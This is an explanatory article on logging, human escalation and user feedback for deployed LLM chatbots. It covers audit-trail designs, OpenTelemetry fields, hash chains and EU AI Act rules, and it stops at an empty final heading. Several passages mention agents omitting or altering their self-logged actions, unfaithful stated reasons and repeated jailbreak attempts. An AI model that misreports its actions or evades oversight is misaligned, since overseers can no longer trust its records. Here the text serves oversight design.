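# Audit trails, escalation and user feedback in deployed language model systems

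## How logs, human review and user feedback fit together

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, a skill it learns from a very large body of writing. Shops, banks, health services and software companies now offer these models to the public, usually through a chat window. A model can give a wrong answer in fluent prose, and two customers with the same question may get different answers. Businesses therefore log what the model does, pass some conversations to people and ask users what they thought of the answers. None of these works well alone, because a reviewer who takes over a conversation needs the record of it, and an engineer can trace a complaint to its cause only if the complaint includes the request number.

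### From message to reply

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that a £60 kettle they bought on sale 41 days ago has stopped working, and asks whether they can have a refund. The customer sees only a text box and, some seconds later, an answer, but several programs run in between.

The shop's software starts with the system prompt, standing instructions that the shop has written and the customer never sees. They cover tone, the topics the bot may discuss and a rule that only staff may approve refunds above £100. The software adds the customer's message and any earlier turns. It then searches the shop's own documents for relevant passages, a step called retrieval, because a general-purpose model has no reliable knowledge of one shop's returns policy. The software sends all of this to the model in a single model call. The model responds with either text for the customer or a tool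 call, a structured request for the software to do something such as look up an order or issue a payment. The software runs the tool, adds the result and calls the model again, sometimes many times for one message.

Classifiers are programs that check both users' messages and the model's replies. Each one scores a message or conversation for signs of a given kind of content, such as threats or attempts to trick the model. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the operator, the classifier flags the conversation for a closer look. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends several layers of such checks, together with plain rules like length limits and lists of banned terms. By default, OpenAI's software runs the checks at the same time as the model and halts the run if one fails. This shortens the customer's wait, but the model may already be working on a message when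 a check stops it.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in daily use that follows this pattern closely. One LLM call sorts each message into one of seven categories and rewrites it as a search query. Two searches then run in parallel, one of help articles and one of business rules that match the customer's circumstances. A second LLM call selects an article and one of three actions: answer, ask a clarifying question, or hand over to a person. Ordinary code limits the number of clarifying questions and controls when a handover may happen.

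Suppose the shop has built its bot the same way. The search finds the returns page (30 days for unwanted goods) and the sale page (no returns). The page on faulty goods would settle the matter, but it ranks eleventh and the software gives the model only the first ten. So the bot asks what is wrong with the kettle, and the customer answers that it trips the fuse. The bot still has the same ten pages, so it asks again in slightly different words, and the second answer doesn't help it decide either. The shop allows two clarifying questions, so the code now passes the conversation to a member of staff, who refunds the £60.

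### What goes into the record

A log is a record that software writes automatically as events happen in a system. A trace links the records of every step in answering one request, including searches and tool calls. For the kettle, the shop could record the following.

| Step | What happened | What the record can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Message arrives | Customer asks for a refund | Time, conversation ID, request ID |
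| Safety check | No flag | Classifier scores and threshold |
| Retrieval | Faulty-goods page ranks eleventh | Search query, page IDs, ranks, scores |
| Tool call | Bot looks up the order | Tool name, order number, result |
| Model call | Bot asks a question, then repeats it | Model version, text in and out, errors |
| Handover | Bot reaches its question limit | Reason, time, who took the case |
| Decision | Staff member refunds £60 | Name, time, grounds |
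| Rating | Thumbs-down and a comment | Comment, conversation ID |

Many logs hold much less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, lists the fields for one model call: a conversation ID if there is one, the model requested and the model that replied, the amount of text in and out, and any error. Developers have to switch on the recording of messages and system instructions, and the standard carries a warning that messages probably contain personal data. A shop that kept the defaults would know that a call had finished normally, but not what its bot had told the customer. Wu and colleagues record far more for every request, including the matching rules, the search scores and the model's stated reason for its choice.

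Engineers keep most logs for debugging. They may record only a sample of requests, edit entries and delete everything after a few weeks, which is often good enough for finding faults. An audit trail is a log complete and protected enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened and who decided it. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects several official definitions. The loosest covers only who used a system and what they did there, while the others describe a chronological record from which an examiner can reconstruct a sequence of events from start to result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the trail to before the request, covering the choice of model, its fine-tuning and its evaluation. These earlier records are useful because a switch to a new model last month might explain odd answers this month.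 The paper also calls for the trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that changes to it can be detected. Designers can achieve this with a hash chain, in which each record carries a fingerprint of the one before. European Union law requires logs for some systems.

If the customer later insists that the bot promised a refund within a day, a file that any of the shop's engineers could have altered is weak evidence of what the bot said. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the stricter standard to its own staff. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a few approved reviewers may read conversations that its systems flag, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can neither suppress nor change.

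### Who holds which part

At least two companies are involved in the shop's chat service. The developer trained the model, and the shop, as the deployer, built the service on it, possibly through a cloud provider. With each call, the shop sends the developer the system prompt, the retrieved pages and the conversation, and the developer adds its own classifier scores. The developer doesn't see the refund, the staff member's reasoning or the thumbs-down unless the shop shares them.

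The developer also keeps its share of the logs for only a short time. By default, OpenAI holds abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. Business customers can apply to have their content excluded, and those that do become responsible for making their users follow OpenAI's policies and for any legally required moderation and reporting. Anthropic's pages differ slightly. *API and data retention* says that the company by default keeps no conversation content from businesses that connect to its models directly, except for its most capable models, where it keeps content for 30 days. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes content within 30 days. Either way, the shop cannot count on the developer's copy after a month. Anthropic keeps flagged material much longer, up to two years for the text and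 up to seven for the classifier scores.

Developers have a reason to keep some logs. Anthropic points out that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier that checks one message at a time would miss the pattern.

The customer has the least information. In Wu and colleagues' system, users see the answer and some related questions, while article IDs, rules and search scores stay inside the company. The owner of the kettle can report that the bot repeated itself but cannot know that the right page ranked eleventh in the search results. The shop alone can reconstruct everything that happened, provided it kept its own trace.

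### Uncertain cases and harmful ones

Escalation means passing a case from the automatic system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or expertise. The kettle case went to a person because the bot could not settle the policy question. If the customer had instead threatened to come to the shop and hurt whoever refused the refund, the conversation would have needed a person who can judge threats, even if the policy was clear and the bot's answer was correct. A safety classifier detects a threat from the wording of the message, while the signs of an uncertain case are missing or conflicting documents, failed attempts and the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

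*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot from the British bank NatWest for customers who report suspicious payments. The bot asks questions and sorts each case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A separate LLM looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs them elsewhere, for instance to a specialist team's phone line. A different set of filters handles abusive and manipulative messages. In tests of the handover check, more than 90% of its handovers were warranted (precision), and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one (recall). But the bank ran those tests with prepared trigger phrases, and a customer in real distress may use none of them.

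The system should escalate an uncertain case to a person when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the person's time. If *p* is the chance that the model is right, *c<sub>w</sub>* the cost of a wrong answer and *c<sub>l</sub>* the cost of the person's time, this means escalating whenever (1 − *p*) × *c<sub>w</sub>* is greater than *c<sub>l</sub>*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *c<sub>l</sub>*/*c<sub>w</sub>*. For example, if a wrong answer about a refund costs the shop £20 and a few minutes of staff time cost £5, the system should escalate when the model is less than 75% likely to be right.

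The problem is *p*. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. When told how accurate predictions of that kind tended to be, GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Without that information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Instructions helped unevenly. Telling Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that an error cost four times as much as a handover raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but the same instruction with room to reason at length raised it to 78.8%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures will have changed. A shop would still have to measure its own model's escalation threshold, because neither size nor family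 predicted it.

Some triggers don't rely on the model's self-estimate. OpenAI recommends two: a limit on failed attempts, which caught the kettle case, and a person's approval for risky actions such as large refunds. A refund for a £400 washing machine would therefore go to the shop's staff even if the right page were at the top of the list. Sending them everything would be worse, however. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that people who must review every action end up rubber-stamping. It also advises companies to log each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity.

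The person who takes over from the system relies on the record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a handover should contain the original request word for word, what the system has tried, why it is escalating, the saved state of the task and a suggested next step. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, staff see the conversation, the bot's attempted answer, the matching rules and up to 50 help articles from the search. With a screen like that, the shop's employee can find the faulty-goods page, eleventh in the search results, and doesn't need to ask about the fuse a third time.

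The reasons given for handovers are also useful in aggregate. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes rules for work shared by people and AI systems, including one that requires a system that declines to answer to give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. If a shop's system often gives "insufficient evidence" for questions about sale items, the shop's documents probably lack the information or its search is failing to find it.

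### Where the rating goes

After the refund, the customer is prompted to rate the chat, clicks thumbs-down and writes that the bot asked the same thing twice. This is explicit feedback, which is what users say about an answer when asked. Implicit feedback is what their behaviour suggests, and the customer had already given some by describing the fault a second time. Researchers classify corrections differently. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, count them as explicit, along with ratings, while Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat a correction in the chat as implicit because nobody requested it.

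Estimates of how often users give feedback vary with the conversations sampled. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the user messages late in long exchanges, but their sample is small and leaves out the many one-question chats. Automatic counts also miss a lot of feedback. Liu and colleagues' own detector caught only about 36% of what people had marked. Most of the feedback they found was negative, and the praise was sometimes misleading, since some users thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

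Complaints can still improve answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers from real conversations, both with and without the user's comment. A large model fixed 89% of the problems with the comment and 70% without it, while a small model fixed 53% with it and 26% without. Another LLM scored the revisions, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations. The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves. On those, the scoring LLM and human checkers agreed closely, and the comment raised the share of problems the large model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%.

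Before anyone acts on the thumbs-down, staff or software triage it, sorting reports by urgency and likely cause and sending each to whoever can act on it. Some complaints concern one person's taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge which comments should change the answer for every user, and just under half passed. A complaint about a repeated question surely would pass, but its cause is harder to see from the comment alone. An engineer who has the conversation ID can open the trace and find the page in eleventh place. Without the ID, the shop might rewrite the system prompt or pay for a bigger model instead.

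Wu and colleagues found much the same fault in their own traces. In a sample of 309 queries, the right article was among the first 50 results 97% of the time but came first only 56% of the time. Switching to a different LLM changed the final accuracy by less than a percentage point. Retraining the ranking program raised the share of whole conversations that reviewers judged correct from 86.5% to 88.5%, or four more out of 200. Staff who take over a conversation mark the article that would have answered it, to supply more examples for that training. The company tests each change by replaying past conversations before releasing it to customers.

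## A proposed audit trail for language models

The shop's trace shows that the kettle conversation went wrong because the page on faulty goods ranked eleventh and the software gave the model only the first ten. It doesn't show who set that limit, or whether anyone tested it before the chatbot went live. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 paper by Victor Ojewale, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, computer scientists at Brown University, proposes a record that would show both. It would be a single chronological file of technical events and the decisions people made about them, from the choice of training data to the handling of complaints.

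### Events over a model's life

A developer that trains its own model would start the trail by recording where each part of the training text came from, under what licence, how engineers filtered it and who approved the training run. The shop's part begins later, when it picks a model from a supplier. Ojewale and colleagues want the shop to record that choice too, because the shop takes on the model's limitations and the supplier may later change the model. The entry names the exact version, the licence terms, the uses the shop intends and those it rules out, and the team responsible for the model in production.

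Some companies then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and the trail links each training run to one version of the dataset. The shop only writes a system prompt and connects a search program, but it would still have to number every version of its prompt, search index, tool descriptions and safety rules, and record the author and date of each change. The limit of ten pages would be recorded with these settings. The trail then includes the test results and what the tests covered, followed by the decision to release the service, who made it and on what conditions.

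Once the service is live, the trail records which version ran where, for which users and with which settings. For each complaint or incident, it also records when someone noticed the problem, who triaged it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided to do.

Small pieces of code, which the paper calls emitters, write most of the entries. They sit inside the training software, the release process and the live server, and each sends an entry to the trail when something happens there. People write the rest, which can be approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose) or attestations (formal statements such as "the licence covers this use"). Each of these entries gives the name of the person who decided, the reasons, what the decision applies to and any supporting documents. Engineers already have good tools for tracking versions of code and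 data, but the reasons for a change and the name of whoever allowed it tend to end up in email.

Every entry has the same core fields: an ID, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, the IDs of the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, two fingerprints for the hash chain and an optional signature. The IDs let an investigator retrieve one deployment's events in order. Industries could add their own rules. For example, a rule for high-risk systems might require an approval before any entry that reports a completed deployment, and a simple program could then list unapproved releases.

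The shop's supplier is unlikely to hand over its training records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for such cases. The supplier would publish a reference to an entry in its private trail, along with a few harmless details such as the version number and a fingerprint of the model file. If a court or regulator later obtained the private entry, the shop could check that it was the one the supplier had pointed to.

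### The software and the two scenarios

Ojewale and colleagues built part of this design as a small open-source Python library. Developers can attach it with a few lines of code to the training software of Hugging Face, a company whose tools many AI developers use. The library then writes an entry when fine-tuning starts, after each pass through the data, at each evaluation and whenever the software saves a copy of the model. Another component monitors requests to a live model. A command-line tool prompts whoever approves a release for their reasons and writes the answers to the same file. A separate function checks the hash chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred.

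The library shows that a programmer can add this kind of trail to common tools without rewriting them. Ojewale and colleagues expect it to add little overhead but publish no timings. They do not report any company using it or any auditor trying to investigate anything with it. The signed pointers between companies have been proposed but not implemented.

The paper gives two invented scenarios. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank's underwriters later judge the loan unsuitable. The trail would show investigators which version of the model was live, which prompt template and search settings it used, and who had approved its release to that group of customers. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse its other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

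In the other scenario, a health system's assistant drafts notes for doctors, and the patient safety office notices late follow-ups of abnormal test results. Its investigators need to know, among other things, how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any changes. The paper no longer addresses that question when it returns to this scenario to show how the trail would help. The trail it describes covers versions, templates, the rules on reviewing drafts and checks for completeness. The clinic would need a record of what happened to each note to tell whether doctors were signing drafts unread or a template was leaving out follow-ups, and these problems need different remedies.

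Ojewale and colleagues describe both investigations but did not run them, so the trail always contains what the investigators look for. A harder test would give the records of a real incident to two groups of investigators, one with the trail and one without, and compare what they found and how long they took. The authors also call for field studies.

The mortgage case has a similar gap. From the library's entries alone, the bank would know which version of the chatbot had answered the customer, but not what the answer was. For each request to the live model, the library stores the web address path, the response time, fingerprints of the request and the response and, optionally, a short preview of the text. A fingerprint, or hash, is a fixed-length string computed from a text, which can confirm that a text somebody produces is the original but does not contain the text. Ojewale and colleagues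 therefore expect companies to keep fuller logs elsewhere, under tighter access, and to refer to them from the trail.

### The record of a single request

The shop's fuller log would keep a record of each request. The record below covers the customer's last message to the bot, after the second clarifying question. All the values are made up.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
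| IDs | Request 7f31, conversation 2209 | Which records belong together? |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | When did it happen, and in what order? |
| User | Customer a83f (a pseudonym) | Has the same person had this problem before? |
| Model | Requested "chat-large"; "chat-large-1014" replied | Which model wrote the text? |
| Prompt | Returns prompt, version 12 | What standing instructions applied? |
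| Retrieved documents | 1: returns page, v7, score 0.83. 2: sale page, v3, score 0.81. Eight others. Not passed on: 11, faulty-goods page, v5, score 0.62 | What information did the model have? |
| Tool call | Look up order 58213. Result: kettle, £60, on sale, bought 41 days ago | What did the software do, and what came back? |
| Classifier scores | Threat 0.01, manipulation 0.02; threshold 0.80 | Did a safety check flag the message, or nearly? |
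| Final reply | "I'm passing you to a colleague who can look into this." | What did the customer read? |
| Handover | Question limit reached, 14:07:25 | Why did a person take over? |
| Human decision | Staff member 14, 14:19, refunded £60 under the faulty-goods page | Who decided, and on what grounds? |

The record has two names for the model because suppliers often keep the same general name when they change the version behind it. "Prompt version 12" is useful only if the shop has kept the text of that version, and the shop also needs to keep old versions of its web pages. If someone rewrites the returns page in January, an earlier record that gives only the page's ID will point to text that the model never received.

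The shop also has to log more search results than it uses. If it logged only the ten pages that reached the model, the record would look complete without the faulty-goods page, and an engineer might conclude that the shop had never written one.

The threshold belongs next to the scores because the shop may change it. A message that scored 0.75 last week, when the threshold was 0.80, was not flagged. An investigator who knew only this week's threshold of 0.70 would wonder why nobody had looked at it. The grounds for the refund also matter, because if the employee had written "goodwill gesture" instead of citing the faulty-goods page, nobody would have had a reason to repair the search.

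### OpenTelemetry's fields

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are meant to provide common names for these records. If the shop invented its own format, an outside auditor would have to learn it, and a new supplier's tools might not read it. Under the conventions, a trace consists of spans, each of which records one step with its start and end times. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a 2026 post introducing the conventions, a span for the whole task contains one span for each model call and one for each tool the software runs. If a customer waited 45 seconds, an engineer can see which step took 40 of them.

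OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for much of the kettle record, including the model names, conversation ID, messages, search query, retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Each document should come with at least an ID and a relevance score. Developers can use the evaluation score fields to mark an answer as relevant or correct, and these fields could perhaps hold classifier scores too. The list has a field for a prompt's name but none for its version, a staff member's decision or a hash chain. The shop could add its own fields for these, but they would again be non-standard.

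The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository still had no official release on August 21, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. On December 4 Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found everything in the repository still labelled "Development", which means names can change. Holloran, a software developer, advises teams to stay on a fixed version of the recording software they use.

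Holloran also found that suppliers differ in how they count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read. Suppliers store, or cache, text that a customer sends repeatedly. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic leaves them out. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and 9,000 of them come from the cache, OpenAI reports 10,000 and Anthropic reports 1,000. OpenTelemetry's convention is to include cached tokens, so a program that copies Anthropic's number straight into the standard field records too few.

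The larger problem for an audit is that OpenTelemetry serves engineers who want to find faults without storing every trace. Some of its fields must be filled in at the start of a span so that a program called a sampler can decide whether to keep the trace. A shop that keeps one trace in a hundred will still notice that its search has become slow, but it will probably have no trace of a single case like the kettle.

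### An Internet-Draft for AI agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (2026), by Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI, starts from the needs of auditors and sets out a format for agents, LLM systems that take actions with little human involvement. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page lists it as an individual submission outside the organisation's publication streams, so it has no standing as a standard. The current version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. Interest at the IETF has been limited so far. In July 2026 the organisation declined a request for a session on the same subject, according to the history of Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

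Sharif requires twelve fields in every record, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action (such as a tool call, decision, error or escalation), the outcome and a fingerprint of the previous record. An escalation record must also give the reason and the recipient. When a person overrides the agent, an optional field can hold a pseudonym for that person, their reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. The shop could use this field to record its employee's refund. OpenTelemetry's list has no equivalent.

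However, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record and allows only their fingerprints. A company that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system. In Sharif's example, a payment agent transfers £500. An auditor can see that the agent screened the payment against a sanctions list, approved it with a confidence of 0.97 and sent it. The amount is visible only because an optional field for costs contains it. The record does not show the recipient, because it holds the details of the transfer only as a fingerprint.

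Fingerprints also protect privacy less than the draft suggests. Sharif writes that they cannot be reversed, but someone who knows the format of a refund request and the order number can compute the fingerprint for £1, £2 and so on until one matches. To prevent this, the calculation must include a secret value when the data is short and predictable.

| What the record holds | Ojewale and colleagues' library | OpenTelemetry | Sharif's draft |
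|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and replies | Fingerprints, optional preview | Full text, if switched on | Fingerprints |
| Retrieved documents | No field of their own | IDs and scores | No field of their own |
| Tool calls | No field of their own | Arguments and results, if switched on | Tool name and fingerprints |
| Decisions by people | Approvals, waivers, attestations | None | Handovers and overrides |
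| Hash chain | Yes | No | Yes |

The shop would need to combine these approaches. OpenTelemetry's fields could describe each request, Ojewale and colleagues' entries could record how the system's setup came about, and a hash chain could protect both. Like Sharif, Ojewale and colleagues present their design as a way to help with Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which concerns automatic logs.

### A hash chain with three records

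In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current record and on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) + record i)

H is the function that computes the fingerprint, and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text end to end. Ojewale et al. and Sharif both use SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 64 characters. A much simpler function is enough for a calculation by hand. It writes the previous fingerprint and the new record side by side as one number, divides that number by 97 and keeps the remainder.

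Suppose the bot did promise the customer a refund within a day. The shop chains three facts: the customer bought the kettle 41 days ago, the bot promised the money within 1 day, and staff refunded £60. It records them as the two-digit numbers 41, 01 and 60. The chain also needs a starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in the Brown library and 10 in this example.

- Record 1: 10 and 41 make 1041, which leaves a remainder of 71.
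- Record 2: 71 and 01 make 7101, which leaves 20.
- Record 3: 20 and 60 make 2060, which leaves 23.

The refund takes four days, the customer complains, and someone at the shop quietly changes the promise from 1 day to 5.

| Record | Original | Fingerprint | After the edit | Correct fingerprint now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: days since purchase | 41 | 71 | 41 | 71 |
| 2: days promised | 01 | 20 | 05 | 24 |
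| 3: pounds refunded | 60 | 23 | 60 | 35 |

The file still contains the old fingerprints, so a checking program computes 24 for record 2, finds 20 and reports a mismatch. If the culprit replaces the 20 with 24, record 3 fails the check, because its fingerprint of 23 was computed from the 20. In a file of a million records, a change to record 2 would make every fingerprint after it wrong.

The simple function can give two different texts the same fingerprint. For example, a promise of 98 days also gives record 2 a fingerprint of 20, so a change from 01 to 98 would go unnoticed. SHA-256 is designed to make finding a second text with the same fingerprint infeasible in practice.

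But a better function doesn't help against an insider who recomputes the fingerprints. The method is public, and anyone who can write to the file can replace 20 and 23 with 24 and 35. The new chain is consistent, so a checking program will accept it. The shop can catch this only if it has already stored the latest fingerprint, 23, somewhere the insider can't change it. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping services, and Sharif recommends a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes, preferably controlled by a compliance team or an outside auditor. Digital signatures also help if the insider doesn't have the signing key.

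An insider can alter records undetected until the shop lodges its next fingerprint. If the shop lodges one every midnight, someone can still rewrite the afternoon's records at eleven in the evening. According to Sharif, computing a fingerprint takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond per record, and a signature takes one or two milliseconds. An outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to get one for a whole batch of records.

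Insiders can also remove records from the end. Records 1 and 2, with fingerprints 71 and 20, are a valid chain on their own, and nothing in them shows that a third followed. Checking the chain alone can detect a gap at the start or in the middle, but detecting a missing end requires comparing the chain with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write that checking the chain confirms that nobody has cut the trail short.

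Sharif's draft addresses this by ending each session with a closing record, which contains a fingerprint for the whole session and can also give the number of records. But sessions sometimes crash before writing one, so if an insider deletes the last few records, including the closing one, the log looks like that of a crashed session. Each session also has its own chain, so deleting the whole kettle conversation could go undetected unless someone outside already held its session fingerprint. The Brown library keeps all events in one chain, so deleting a conversation from the middle would be detectable.

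### Events that nobody recorded

A chain protects only what a program or a person has written down. If the shop's software pays a refund without recording it, the entries before and after the refund still link up, and checking the fingerprints won't reveal the omission. Large companies have had incomplete logs too. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a gap in the audit log of its AI assistant Copilot.

Who writes the record therefore matters. Sharif lets agents log their own actions in less demanding settings but admits that an agent could leave some out or change them. An LLM may do so without any intent to deceive, because its summary of its own actions is generated text and can contain errors. In stricter settings, Sharif wants a separate component to record the actions, such as a gateway through which all of the agent's requests pass.

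A gateway can't record actions that bypass it, so it is safer for the component that performs an action to log it. For a refund, the payment program should log the order, the amount and the result as part of making the payment, and refuse to pay if it can't write the entry. Similarly, the search program should log the pages it returns, and the screen where staff approve refunds should log who approved each one. Another individual draft on the IETF's site takes a similar approach. It distributes audit logging across the systems involved and passes shared context between them, so that an auditor can link an action to the instruction behind it.

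Sharif's first version allowed systems to write every record after the event. Developers who had built software on it pointed out that such a log cannot prove that a permission check came before the action. The August version therefore requires systems to record a refused or escalated decision before anything else happens. High-risk systems must also write a record before and after every action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message or moving money. This takes more storage, but not a prohibitive amount. Sharif estimates 10 to 20 megabytes a day for an agent that produces 10,000 records. Having a record on each side of an action also makes some gaps visible. If the trail has an authorisation for a refund but no result, the shop knows it must check whether the customer was paid.

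If both records are missing, the shop can detect the gap only by comparing its trail with another source. Suppose its payment provider lists 212 refunds for November and the trail has 209. Three refunds went unrecorded, and the shop can look for them by date and amount. For model calls, it could compare its request IDs with the supplier's logs, if the supplier still has them.

### What a complete log can explain

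Suppose the shop has recorded everything, nobody has tampered with the file, and the bot has wrongly told another customer that sale items can never be returned. The log contains the question, the ten pages the model received, the version of the prompt and the reply. Ojewale and colleagues write that such a record establishes the order of events but does not show that one event caused another.

Some companies also log the model's own reason for its choice, which in this case might be "The sale page excludes returns." That may well be the cause, but the model generates a reason in the same way as any other text, and a plausible one would look the same whether or not it had affected the answer. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and others on unfaithful explanations in models' written reasoning. An engineer who takes the stated reason at face value might rewrite the sale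 page when the actual cause was a sentence in the system prompt.

The payment agent's confidence of 0.97 in Sharif's example needs the same caution, given the overconfidence that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found.

An engineer can test a suspected cause by running the request again with one thing changed. This requires the full text of the prompt, the pages and the messages, since fingerprints can't be fed to a model. The engineer also needs the recorded results of the tool calls, because a fresh order lookup might show that the kettle has since been refunded, and a fresh call to the payment program might refund it a second time.

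The model may give a different answer to identical inputs because most systems choose each word partly at random. Developers can often set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time someone repeats the request.

One rerun therefore proves very little. Suppose the bot gives the wrong answer about sale items one time in 20. A single rerun will be correct 95% of the time, and the engineer may conclude that the customer misread the reply. Twenty reruns will all be correct about 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). The engineer needs 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

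Comparing two versions of the request takes even more runs, but it gets closer to explaining the error. The engineer might run the request 200 times with the original ten pages and 200 times with the faulty-goods page added. If the wrong answer appears 11 times in the first set and never in the second, the missing page very probably contributed to the error. The engineer still can't say why the model gave this customer the wrong answer when it answered most others who asked the same thing correctly.

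## European Union rules on logs and incident reports

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has logging rules that cover only high-risk systems. If the shop sold its kettles in the EU, the Act would not require it to keep a record of what its chatbot told customers. Separate rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

### Which systems are high-risk

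A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. The listed purposes include screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing who can get a loan or public benefits, and several uses by police, border authorities and courts. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how capable its model is. The same LLM can answer product questions and rank job candidates, but only the ranking is a high-risk use. Providers of ordinary chatbots must ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine, and data protection law covers any personal data in the logs, but the Act's logging articles don't apply.

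Some systems on the list can be exempt from the label because they do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as putting CVs into a standard format. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as a tool that scores applicants on their work history.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. An employer can become a provider unintentionally. If its recruiters set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, they have given it a high-risk purpose, and the employer takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation and technical access and disclose the chatbot's known limitations, unless it has clearly ruled out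 high-risk uses. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, spells out this duty.

### Logs and monitoring

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people notice when the system may be causing a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's unfinished compliance guide, mistakenly presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

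Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Courts can order companies to keep logs for longer, as one did with ChatGPT logs. The European Commission's AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to keep data it needs.

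A provider that builds on another company's model needs its own copy of the logs, since the model's developer may delete them within a month. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is still short compared with the ten years the provider must keep the system's technical documentation. An investigator in 2035 could therefore find full documentation of a hiring tool from 2028 but no records of the applicants it rejected.

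Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release, under a written plan. Some of the data will come from deployers, who must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider of problems. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the plans, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

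### When an incident is serious

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination can be such a breach even if nobody is physically harmed.

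The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report such an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This is shortened to 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several EU countries.

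A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. An engineer who rewrites the system prompt to see whether the problem goes away could break this rule.

Under Article 73, companies that already report incidents under comparable laws have less to report. Makers of medical devices, for example, report only breaches of fundamental rights.

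### The position in December 2026

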